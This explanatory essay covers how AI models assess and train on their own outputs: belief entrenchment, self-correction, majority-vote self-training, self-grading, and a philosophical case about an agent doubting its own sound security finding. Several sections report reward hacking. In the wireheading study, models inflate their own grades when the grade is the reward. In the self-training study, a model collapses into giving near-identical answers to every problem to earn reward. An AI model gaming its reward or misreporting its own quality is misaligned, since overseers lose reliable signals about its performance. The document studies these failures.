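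A few markets are not enough to show who forecasts better overall, and an early move towards the right answer may be luck. GPT-5.5 was also overconfident in FutureSim. It gave a probability of at least 50% to 27.4% of its wrong final answers, and at least 75% to 9.1% of them. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol may do better. As of October 2026, these results suggest that the best AI forecasters can compete with a betting market on some questions, but they don't show that these forecasters reliably match one.

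## Models whose only evidence is their own output

A forecasting agent can wait for events to show whether it was right, but for many questions that check never comes or comes too late. A doctor may have to act on a diagnosis before the test results arrive, and no future event will settle what the writer of an old letter meant. Without such a check, a language model can still reconsider its answer, compare it with others it might have given, or grade it. Developers can then train the model on these judgments, which changes how it forms later beliefs. However, the judgments may contain the same mistakes as the answers.

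### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

Suppose an engineer is 80% confident that a bridge is safe and orders a load test. Safe bridges pass the test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 40% of the time, so the probability that this bridge passes is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

If the bridge passes, her confidence should rise to 0.72 / 0.80 = 90%. If it fails, her confidence should fall to 0.08 / 0.20 = 40%. On average, her confidence after the test will be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, the same as before the test.

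Statisticians call this the martingale property. If b is a reasoner's credence and Δb is the next change in it, then for a rational reasoner

E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p.

A rational reasoner can sometimes predict the direction of its next update, so the common summary that it can't is slightly too strong. The engineer can predict that her confidence will probably rise. But the likely rise is only 10 points and the unlikely fall is 40, so the expected change is zero. If she expected her confidence to average 85% after the test, she would already have reason to be 85% confident.

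He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test whether language models argue themselves further into what they already believe. They measured a model's credence before and after each step of reasoning, over many questions, and fitted a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b.

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that higher credences tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones, a pattern the researchers call belief entrenchment.

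For example, with a slope of 0.10 and an intercept of −0.05, a belief at 0.8 changes by 0.10 × 0.8 − 0.05 = +0.03 per step on average, and a belief at 0.2 changes by −0.03. A belief at 0.5 doesn't change on average. Each step increases the average distance from 0.5 by a tenth, so a belief that starts at 0.8 will average about 0.98 after five steps, even if the model has learned nothing new.

A score of zero doesn't guarantee good reasoning. A model that never changes its mind has a slope of zero, and so does a model that adds five points to every credence, even though its updates are predictable.

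### How common entrenchment is

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. The first came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite counterarguments. For the third, the model had to decide, as a conference chair would, whether to accept a research paper after reading its abstract and reviews. In separate runs, each model received no special instructions, an instruction to consider that it might be wrong, or an instruction to argue only for its existing belief.

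The score was positive in 51 of the 54 settings that used ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The average absolute score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper review. The three negative scores all came from paper review under the instruction to argue only for the existing belief, which is odd, because that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment.

Asking the models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that request and 0.075 without instructions. The researchers also had two copies of each model debate each other. In forecasting, none of the 18 debate scores differed reliably from zero, but in paper review the score was higher with debate than without it in 13 of 18 settings. DeepSeek R1, the only model tested that had been trained to reason at length, showed less entrenchment than the others. The researchers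 left a systematic study of such models to future work, so the results may not apply to the reasoning models of late 2026.

In forecasting, the settings with higher Martingale Scores also had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line for chain-of-thought reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to a Brier score above 0.25. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, so even the least entrenched settings did little better than that. The researchers describe entrenchment as a cause of the poor forecasts, but they mainly compared settings with one another. A model that knows little about current events might both forecast badly and be too easily persuaded by its own arguments.

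They did not find the same link between the score and accuracy in paper review, and suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as right answers. So far, the link has been found only on questions with known answers, although the score is meant for questions without them.

### Whose belief the score measures

The credences came from a judge, a second model (usually GPT-4o) that was told to read the reasoning as an independent observer and, after each step, give its own probability that the claim was true. The score therefore reflects both how one-sided the model's reasoning is and how easily the judge is persuaded. A judge that shared the model's first impressions and gave too much weight to one-sided arguments could produce a positive slope by itself.

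He et al. compared GPT-4o's readings with those of three other models and two people. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, though the people rated only about 20 problems each. This agreement makes it unlikely that the readings were arbitrary, but people and models may be swayed by the same arguments.

Random errors in the readings are less of a worry, because they lower the slope. If the judge happens to read the first credence too high, the next reading will tend to be lower, which looks like a change of mind. Let V be the variance of the true credences and s² the variance of independent errors in each reading. The measured slope will then be about

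(β₁V − s²) / (V + s²).

Independent errors in the credences lower the measured slope. If the true credences have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors have one of 0.05, a true slope of 0.10 is measured as 0.058 and a true slope of zero as −0.038. Independent errors therefore can't explain 51 positive scores, and the true slopes may be steeper than the reported ones. The errors would lower the slope less if they were similar from one step to the next, which is plausible because the judge filled in all the credences in a single reply.

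A system could calculate such a score from its own reasoning record without waiting for outcomes, which makes it attractive for self-improvement. However, the score doesn't show what needs fixing. If beliefs at 80% regularly drift to 83%, the system may have been too cautious at the start, in which case it should start at 83%, or its later reasoning may have been too one-sided, in which case it should give its later arguments less weight. To find out which, it would have to know how often such claims are true. Reasoning in these experiments tended to move credences slightly closer to the truth, so at least some of the movement was an improvement.

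### Asking a model to correct itself

Reconsidering can also change a model's answer, and researchers once hoped that models would fix many of their mistakes this way. The best-known negative result is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang and colleagues (2023). According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), they found that, without outside feedback, models frequently failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems.

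A little arithmetic shows why this is hard. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. On review, it corrects 15% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. It gains three answers and loses four, and ends with 79. In general, if its accuracy is a, it corrects a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share g of its right ones, then the review helps only if

f(1 − a) > ga.

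When a model that is 80% accurate revises its own answers, its accuracy rises only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than four times the share of right answers it makes wrong. At 95% accuracy, the first share must be more than 19 times the second. A more accurate model therefore needs better judgment to avoid lowering its accuracy by revising.

If someone tells the model which answers are wrong, it leaves the right ones alone, and the same review raises its score to 83. An experiment that supplies this hint, even indirectly, can make a model look able to correct itself when it can only retry answers it has been told are wrong.

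Recent tests are more specific about where self-correction might work. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* compares different tasks, having the same model answer, criticise and revise without tools, answer keys or human feedback. Results may differ between tasks partly because models can sometimes check an answer against explicit constraints. For example, a model can count the lines of a poem that had to have 14, but it can't check the date of a treaty just by rereading its own answer.

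*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gives small models access to the correct verdicts. A model that can't improve even with this help won't improve without it, but success with the verdicts would not show that the model could do without them.

### The same mistake in new words

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The task had many possible answers but a few firm rules, including that the models could not copy existing test questions.

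Of the 256 first attempts, 59 met all the rules. For each failure, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice, and tried again. The average pass rate then rose from 23% to 44%.

Some of this apparently large gain would be expected without reflection, because the valid first attempts still counted and new attempts could only add to them. When the models invented questions from scratch, their initial pass rate was 17.2%. Replacing each failure with a new attempt that had the same chance of passing would have raised the rate to about 31%, and after reflection it was 28%. When the models instead looked for existing trick questions outside the test, the same calculation gives 49%, and the actual rate was 60%. Reflection may have helped with searching, but it did no better than trying again on the harder task of inventing questions.

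The errors also tended to persist. Of the 567 attempts that failed again after reflection, 85.4% broke the same kind of rule as before, compared with the 74.7% expected if the failures had been spread at random among the usual kinds. Models sold for extended reasoning did not benefit more from reflection than the others. OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and falsely wrote that it was not part of the test. On its second attempt, the model chose the same riddle again and defended the same false claim.

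The models had outside help throughout. Three language model judges, working with a list of known test questions, checked every item, and one vote against an item was enough to fail it. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human graders. Still, the models were told that something was wrong, and they often repeated the mistake. The reasoning in *More Yap Less Meaning* suggests they would be unlikely to do better if they also had to find their own failures.

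### Rewarding the most common answer

Training a model on its own verdicts changes how it answers every later question, whereas a bad review affects only one answer. Such training can work surprisingly well at first. Suppose a model gets a maths problem right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered over many different values. A single answer will probably be wrong, but the most common of 32 answers will almost certainly be right.

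Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a model's most common answer to each problem in place of an answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Solutions whose final answer matched the most common one received 1 point, and the rest received 0. Training adjusted the weights based on these scores, then repeated the process with new problems.

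On two of the three training sets, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers, roughly doubling the model's average score on competition problems it had not trained on. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, the score rose at a similar rate until somewhere between 400 and 600 training steps, then collapsed, while training with the correct answers kept improving the model.

After the collapse, the model wrote long strings of nearly random text and then gave almost the same final answer to every problem. The model received a high reward for this because the reward depended only on whether its answers agreed with each other. The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, so anyone tracking only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

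Training reinforces milder errors in the same way. If a wrong answer is slightly more common than the right one, it scores more points, which makes it more common and raises its score in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Like the right-or-wrong reward, this training destroys information about uncertainty. Before training, the model may give its most common answer 31 times out of 32 on one question and 15 times out of 32 on another, which gives a user reason to trust the first answer more. If training runs to its limit, the model gives the same answer all 32 times on both questions.

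### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse, and they need different amounts of outside evidence. The first is to stop training when accuracy peaks, which requires some known answers. Holding back 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174) was enough to find a good stopping point.

The second is to record the model's most common answer to each question before training and use these as a fixed answer key. This needs no known answers. The model can no longer earn full marks by giving one answer to everything, because the key doesn't change as the model does. Training became much more stable and worked about as well as the original method did at its best. But if the key contains a wrong answer, the training still rewards it.

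The third is to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The researchers chose these either by how often the model got them right, which requires known answers, or by how strongly its answers agreed, which doesn't. Both ways of choosing kept the model improving for much longer. This makes sense because the most common answer is more reliable on easy problems, but it also means that the method is safest where the model has least to learn.

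A model can sometimes label harder problems by combining its answers to easier ones. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, give the example of asking what year the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. The model first answers who issued it (King George III) and then when he died (1820), and trains on 1820 as the answer to the full question. In their experiments on reasoning and program writing, labels made this way were more accurate than the model's direct answers.

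The combining rule provides information that the model's own verdict lacks, but the rule has to be correct. For example, one can add large numbers by splitting them into blocks, adding the blocks separately and joining the results. Since 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, this gives 1133 + 2244 = 3377, which is right. But for 1160 + 2245, joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 gives 33105, when the right answer is 3405. People supplied both the rule and a filter to remove such cases. Without the filter, the model improved at first and then got worse.

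Errors in the parts also accumulate. One experiment used routes through a chain of rooms. If a model gets 99.4% of single rooms right, and its errors are independent, a route through 13 rooms will be right about 92% of the time. At 79.9% per room, it will be right about 5% of the time. In the experiment, models that started at these two levels of accuracy ended with average scores of 80.9% and 19.4% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms.

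### Grades that nobody else checks

A developer could also ask the model to grade its own work and use the grade as the reward, instead of comparing answers. Africa and Ting (2025) tested this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, using two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of success instead of succeeding. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains rather than look for food.

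The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. They were trained in three versions. In the first, the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. Because the second and third versions used the same instructions, any difference between them must come from letting the grade control the reward.

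When a model's own grade was its reward, the average grade for summaries ended up about 0.92 above the measured quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. For film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, grades used as the reward were only about 0.20 too high. Llama-3.1-8B mostly stopped producing good summaries, with a measured quality of about 0.05, compared with 0.20 under the outside reward. Mistral-7B inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, so a model can both learn a task and grade itself too highly.

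A model that honestly grades its summary 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, while a model that always claims 1 gets 1. The honest model can match that reward only by writing perfect summaries. But under RLCR, exaggeration lowers the reward because the penalty depends on whether the answer is right.

The summary figures probably overstate how wrong the models were. The measure of quality, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. This may explain some of the 0.55 gap. A high grade also need not reflect a sincere opinion, because the model may only have learned which number is rewarded. But if a system later used these grades to decide which of its summaries to rely on, they would function as very inaccurate beliefs.

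A model can favour its own work even when it gains nothing by doing so. He et al. mention research showing that language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers and more positive wording. Suppose a model writes two answers, prefers the longer one, and trains on it. Its next answers will be longer, and it will rate them highly too. The high rating looks like independent confirmation, but the same preference for length produced both the answer and the rating. Rewarding a model when its belief agrees with its own assessment has a similar weakness, since a false belief can agree perfectly with a mistaken assessment.

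### Training self-assessment with known answers

Some researchers have responded by training the model to judge itself, using verdicts that come from outside the model. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) started from STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions. They argue that this makes the model overconfident because it never sees its own failed reasoning labelled as a failure.

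Their method, EpiCaR, keeps the failures. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares them with the known answer. The right solutions become examples of how to reason, as in STaR. In addition, the model learns to answer the question "Is the answer correct?" with "yes" for each right solution and "no" for each wrong one. Its credence is

c = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

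where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities it gives to the two words. The process runs three times, and each round starts with the model from the previous one.

The table compares STaR with EpiCaR, giving STaR's figure first in each cell. All the models trained on MATH, a set of competition problems. GSM8K contains easier school problems that they had not trained on.

| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
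|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B, MATH | 7.4 / 8.6 | 0.38 / 0.11 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.22 / 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 13.5 / 14.4 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.37 / 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, MATH | 38.2 / 42.3 | 0.12 / 0.30 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| Qwen-3-8B, MATH | 49.5 / 49.8 | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.71 / 0.80 | 0.26 / 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 32.2 / 37.5 | 0.34 / 0.22 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.33 / 0.28 |
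| Qwen-3-8B, GSM8K | 88.0 / 89.5 | 0.22 / 0.36 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.15 / 0.22 |

The clearest gain is in discrimination: the Qwen models became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on MATH barely changed, so its gain reflects better self-assessment and not just more skill. The calibration results are less consistent. Calibration got worse for Qwen-3-1.7B and for the smallest Llama model, which solved about 3% of the problems but remained highly confident.

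The last row shows a different fault, underconfidence. Qwen-3-8B got 89.5% of the GSM8K problems right, so overconfidence can account for at most 10.5 points of its calibration error of 36, and the rest must come from underconfidence. The model had learned to lower its confidence on competition problems, where it was wrong about half the time, and probably lowered it too much on easier ones as a result. Yeom and colleagues point out that the training teaches a model to separate right from wrong answers but doesn't directly teach it to match its confidence to its accuracy.

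A model can use these credences to vote over several of its answers, giving more weight to the ones it trusts. In Yeom and colleagues' tests, a weighted vote over 10 answers from an EpiCaR model worked as well as an unweighted vote over 30 from a STaR model. A weighted vote could overrule a popular wrong answer, which a simple majority would reinforce.

In EpiCaR, every "yes" and "no" comes from an answer key, so the paper doesn't show that a model can learn from its own verdicts alone. The model does learn to judge new answers when no key is available. But as the GSM8K results show, someone would still need a few problems of the new kind with known answers to check whether the model's credences match how often it is right.

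### Deciding which feedback to trust

Outside evidence can also be wrong, and a learner may have no direct way to identify false labels or faulty rewards. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Learning to Trust Experience* that it could look for signs of them in how its own behaviour changes as it learns. They reason that its behaviour should gradually settle if feedback is reliable, but keep shifting in inconsistent directions if feedback is misleading.

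Their framework, Monitor–Trust–Regulator, has three parts. The monitor tracks how much the learner's behaviour changes, how consistently it prefers the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. The trust estimator turns these signs into a weight w between 0 and 1 for each experience. The regulator multiplies the usual learning step by that weight:

θ_new = θ − η · w · ∇L.

Here θ is the learner's weights, η is the step size and ∇L is the direction of change indicated by the feedback. An experience with w = 0.2 therefore has a fifth of its normal influence. Trust changes slowly, and the learner never rules anything out permanently, so it can come to accept a source it once doubted.

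Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with some of its rewards corrupted. The average score rose from 805 to 854, a small gain given how much the runs varied, but the worst result improved from 383 to 634. In a second test, random values sometimes replaced the true rewards, but only in certain states of the simulation. The average score rose from 1,054 to 1,914. Trust fell while the rewards were corrupted, then recovered.

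The researchers also trained a small image classifier on false labels, such as 8 for every 3, for the first 30% of its training, and on correct labels after that. It ended with about 98% accuracy. Its uncertainty dropped during the false phase and stayed low, which they interpret as lasting damage to its beliefs, hidden by its good performance. This argument is weak because a classifier that is right 98% of the time should be confident. Uncertainty also normally changes during training, so it could distinguish early steps from late ones even if every label had been correct. In this experiment, the system monitored the learning but did not correct it.

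The runner still gets its rewards from the simulation, so the method weighs outside evidence rather than replacing it. The tests did not involve language models. A deeper problem is that the method treats consistency as a sign of reliability. Random rewards are inconsistent and fairly easy to notice, but a source can be consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues accept that the learner's internal signs may not help against feedback designed to deceive it. An unintentional error could also escape notice. If a reference book dated every treaty four years too early, it would seem reliable to a system that learned from it until the system compared the book with another source.

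## A security reviewer that doubts its own sound conclusion

An AI agent may accept mistaken criticism of its own reasoning. In an example Agolli constructs, an agent examines the source code of a widely used software library. It traces how one function handles input from untrusted users and concludes that an attacker could use the function to run commands that should be blocked. The inference is sound. Before the agent files its report, an evaluator with an excellent record of catching other agents' mistakes warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator has found no particular error and is wrong this time, but the agent cannot tell. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but still believes that the function is exploitable.

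The agent now believes something it also judges unjustified. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, after a Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. To resolve the conflict, a developer could add a rule that withdraws every conclusion the agent judges unjustified. Agolli calls this rule the veto and argues that it can make an agent worse at telling sound reasoning from defective reasoning, even if the agent's judgments about its own reasoning are usually right.

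### Evidence about the reasoner

The source code is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether an attacker can exploit the function. The evaluator's warning is higher-order evidence because it bears on whether the agent reasoned well about the code, and only through that on whether the function is exploitable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a pilot who works out mid-flight that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond her planned one. She notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair people's judgment without their realising it. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but it gives her a reason to doubt her arithmetic. A colleague on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings would have no such reason. But if fuel were leaking from the tank, both should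 doubt the conclusion.

This makes higher-order evidence awkward to use. If the pilot calculated correctly, her readings still support her conclusion, and she would lose a well-supported belief if she gave it up because of a fact about herself. But she can't make a policy of ignoring her altitude whenever her calculation seems right, because it would also seem right if she were short of oxygen.

### Three views on what should give way

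Many philosophers hold that it is never rational to believe something while judging the belief unjustified. This principle doesn't specify whether to give up the belief or the judgment, so the security agent could satisfy it either by dropping its conclusion or by rejecting the evaluator's warning.

On the defeat view, the warning removes the justification the code provided, so the agent should give up its conclusion. Its defenders include David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz. Horowitz asks how a pilot who kept both attitudes could explain her own success. She would have to think that her evidence didn't support her belief and that she had reached the truth by luck. If a lack of oxygen made her persist, she would even have to consider that lack lucky. She could also dismiss any warning about her reasoning by citing the conclusion it called into question. Agolli lists Richard Feldman with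 this group, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feldman allowed that a person might respect the evidence by keeping her belief if she had read the evidence correctly.

Michael Titelbaum's right-reason view also rules out akrasia, but he places the mistake in the agent's judgment about justification. He argues that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. On his view, the security agent should keep its conclusion and reject the warning because it reasoned soundly. This is the right answer in the case as Agolli describes it, but an agent that had reasoned badly would also think the answer applied to itself.

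On level-splitting views, both attitudes can be rational at once. The code justifies the agent's conclusion, and the evaluator's record justifies the agent's belief that this conclusion is unjustified. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Allen Coates and Brian Weatherson defend versions of this view. One argument for it is that a rule of good reasoning still applies to people who have evidence that they broke it. The view implies that a reasoner may rationally hold a belief she considers irrational, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

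Only the defeat view supports the veto in this case. A developer who installs the veto therefore takes a side in an open dispute, unless there is a reason for the veto that holds whichever view is correct.

### The case for deferring anyway

Lasonen-Aarnio gives such a reason, although she thinks the agent's belief may be justified. She evaluates a person's disposition, or how they tend to respond across many situations, by comparing it with the other dispositions they could have had. Credible warnings are usually right, so someone who keeps her beliefs despite them will usually be wrong. She would do better overall by giving up her beliefs when warned, even though she would lose some true ones.

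Heeding only the accurate warnings would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people can't normally do this. In her example, a climber who wanted to double-check equipment only after making a mistake would have to be sensitive to mistakes she had failed to notice. Realistically, the climber can either check as a policy or not check.

Agolli accepts this argument for an agent that has no means of telling accurate warnings from misleading ones. But he points out that the agent would only have to tell them apart well enough to do better than it would by always deferring. He also questions whether an AI agent's sensitivity to its mistakes must be available to its self-assessment, since models seem to act on a different confidence from the one they report. He calls an agent "dissociated" if the process by which it keeps or drops conclusions uses an internal signal of whether its reasoning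 was sound, but its self-assessment has access neither to that signal nor to any record of how well the process has worked.

### A thousand warnings

Suppose a dissociated agent has reached 1,000 conclusions and the evaluator has warned against every one. The warning is accurate in 900 cases, where the reasoning was defective, and misleading in 100, where it was sound. Keeping a sound conclusion earns 1 point, keeping a defective one loses 1 point, and dropping a conclusion earns nothing. Agolli also assumes that the soundly reached conclusions are true and the others false.

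The agent's internal signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and in 45 of the 900 defective ones. The self-assessment can't detect this signal, but it can use other information, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed inference. It approves the 60 conclusions for which the check is favourable, because 40 of them are sound. It rejects the other 940, of which only 60 are sound.

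| Internal signal | Check | Sound | Defective | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

If the agent always defers to the evaluator, it keeps no conclusions and scores 0. If it keeps every conclusion, it scores 100 − 900 = −800. Lasonen-Aarnio's argument is therefore right about an agent with only these two options. If the agent keeps a conclusion whenever the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = +50. Adding the veto removes the 101 conclusions in the second row and leaves a score of 38 − 1 = +37.

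The veto lowers the score even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases (92%), approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 defective ones. The agent had already dropped 836 of those defective conclusions, so vetoing them changes nothing. The veto matters only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and in those cases the self-assessment is wrong 57 times, an accuracy of 44%. This lower accuracy is a selection effect. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal is usually present because the reasoning was sound, so the disagreements contain an unusually large share of the self-assessment's mistakes.

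Agolli invented these numbers to show that such an agent is possible, and the result is sensitive to them. More generally, let π be the share of warned conclusions that are sound, v the gain from keeping a sound one and w the loss from keeping a defective one. Following the signal beats always deferring if the signal is more than

(1 − π)w / (πv)

times as likely to be present in sound cases as in defective ones. In the example this threshold is 9, and the signal is 19 times as likely, which leaves a comfortable margin. The case against the veto has a much smaller one. With 57 sound conclusions and 44 defective ones at stake, the veto would start to help if keeping a defective conclusion cost about 1.3 times as much as keeping a sound one gained. A security team that lost days to every false alarm might well be in that position, while a team that feared missing a real vulnerability would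 want the agent to stand firm.

One could still object that overriding its own judgment is a bad habit for an agent, however well it scores. Lasonen-Aarnio argues similarly that people who do better by failing to do what they think they should are lucky, because they would have ignored their judgment just as readily had it been correct. Agolli replies that his agent overrides its judgment selectively. Of the conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, it keeps 57 of the 60 sound ones and only 44 of the 880 defective ones.

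### Why agreement is a poor target

Agolli contrasts the security agent with an auditing agent. The auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The agent correctly rejects the conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps believing it. In this case, the veto would rightly block the conclusion. But both agents are in the same kind of conflict, so a developer can't tell from the conflict alone which attitude to correct.

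Agolli makes the point with two imaginary agents. Each receives 1,000 warnings, 900 of them accurate, and keeps 140 of its conclusions, while its self-assessment rejects all 1,000. The only difference is that 95 of the 140 are sound for one agent and 45 for the other. The veto lowers the better agent's score from +50 to 0 and raises the worse agent's from −50 to 0. A developer could instead make the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps, which Agolli calls the echo. This raises the number of correct assessments from 900 to 950 for the better agent but lowers it to 850 for the worse one. A rule based only on the accuracy of the warnings and how often an agent's conclusions conflict with its self-assessments will treat both agents alike and so harm one of them.

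Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree has the same flaw. The agent can earn the reward by improving its reasoning, but also by abandoning good conclusions or approving bad ones. Nobody has trained a model on exactly this objective, but researchers have seen both failures in related settings. Models often give up correct answers when a user challenges them, and when models are rewarded based on their own grades or majority votes, their grades can become inflated or their accuracy can collapse.

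An improvement can also make an agent less consistent. If the auditing agent had at first missed the problem with the identifiers in its self-assessment and then learned to detect it, a new conflict would appear. A developer who tracked agreement would record this as a step backwards.

### Criticism without a veto

Agolli proposes a principle he calls Comparative Authority. When an agent's self-assessment rejects a conclusion the agent still holds, the agent has a reason to examine the conclusion further but doesn't automatically have to withdraw it. Before letting the self-assessment force a withdrawal, a developer needs evidence that this would help the agent tell sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The self-assessment must also be open to correction without merely echoing the conclusions it assesses.

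The criticism can help the agent decide which of its 140 kept conclusions to report to other investigators. Suppose each report earns or loses a point in the same way, and a check that deducts 0.2 points always reveals whether the reasoning was sound. The agent withholds any report that fails the check.

| What the agent does with the 140 conclusions | Points from reporting |
|---|---|
| Reports only the 39 that its self-assessment approves | 37 |
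| Reports all 140 unchecked | 50 |
| Checks all 140 | 67 |
| Reports the 39 approved ones unchecked and checks the other 101 | 73.8 |

The agent does best by believing all 140 conclusions and using its self-assessment to choose which ones to check. Of the 101 rejected conclusions, 44 are defective, but only one of the 39 approved conclusions is, so checking the approved ones would waste effort. An agent could likewise keep believing that a function is exploitable but mark the finding as contested, or delay an irreversible step such as taking the library offline.

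In the longer run, Agolli would give the self-assessment the information it lacks. With access to the internal signal, it would find that 57 of the 101 disputed conclusions, more than half, were sound, and would approve them. This would remove the conflict without the agent losing anything. A record of how often the agent had been right to stand firm would have the same effect. But the self-assessment should keep its own checks and treat the signal as one input among several, since it is useful only if it can disagree.

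Agolli admits that nobody has shown that any current system is dissociated in his sense. No study has yet measured the signal of sound reasoning on which his argument depends. That signal would also have to keep guiding the agent after a credible warning while remaining inaccessible to its self-assessment. To look for one, he suggests separating soundness from truth by giving agents investigations in which bad reasoning leads to true conclusions or good reasoning from misleading inputs leads to false ones. Researchers could then strengthen or suppress a candidate signal while keeping the evaluator's warning fixed, and check whether the agent's conclusions change while its self-assessment stays the same.

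Without waiting for these experiments, a developer can test a veto by checking a sample of the conclusions it would withdraw. If most of them are sound, the veto would probably do harm, even if the self-assessment is very accurate overall.

### Recalibrating from a track record

The veto only lets an agent keep or drop a conclusion, but the agent could instead adjust its confidence in it. Roush's *Second Guessing* (2009) gives a rule for this: "change your confidence to your believed reliability". Her example is an eyewitness who is 95% confident that John is the murderer and then learns that psychologists have found confident eyewitnesses to be overconfident. Similarly, if an agent finds that the claims it held with 90% confidence were true 70% of the time, it should hold the next such claim at 70%. If they were true 97% of the time, it should raise its confidence.

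In symbols, let P be the agent's credences and PR the objective probability, here the chance that a claim is true given how confident the agent is in it. The rule is

P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z.

If the agent has credence n in q, and believes that claims like q are true with probability z when it has credence n, its credence in q should be z. Roush derives this from the Principal Principle, the widely accepted view that a person's credence in a claim should match what she believes its objective probability to be. A person who kept her credence at n would be ignoring her own belief about the chances.

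The agent's original reasoning still matters under this rule, because its initial credence determines which part of the record applies. An agent may be badly overconfident at 90% and accurate at 60%. A cruder rule would have every reasoner adopt the average reliability of people in her condition, whatever her evidence. On that rule, if people in a certain condition are right 60% of the time, then someone who read the evidence correctly and someone who read it badly should each be 60% confident in their opposite conclusions. Critics object that the good reasoner deserves to be more confident. Roush's rule can have the same consequence if the two start with the same credence and the same record. She considers this an advantage, because the bad reasoner can actually follow the rule, whereas she can't follow advice to believe what the evidence really supports. (Roush also wrote the encyclopedia's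 entry on self-doubt, so its favourable comparison of her rule with its rivals comes from the rule's inventor.)

Another objection is technical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cites Dawid's 1982 result that a forecaster whose credences obey the laws of probability must not revise them in response to a finite record of miscalibration, however bad. Roush avoids the problem by giving the agent a separate estimate of its reliability, which it can update like any other belief. Her rule then requires the agent to be less than perfectly certain or accurate about what its own credences are.

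### Which record, and when to stop

Every claim belongs to many groups, and the record may differ from one to the next. Agolli's numbers show how much the choice can matter. The security agent could compare its conclusion with any of these:

| Past conclusions that the agent consults | Sound | Recommended credence |
|---|---|---|
| All those the evaluator warned against | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Those it kept after the warning | 95 of 140 | 68% |
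| Those it kept and its self-assessment rejected | 57 of 101 | 56% |

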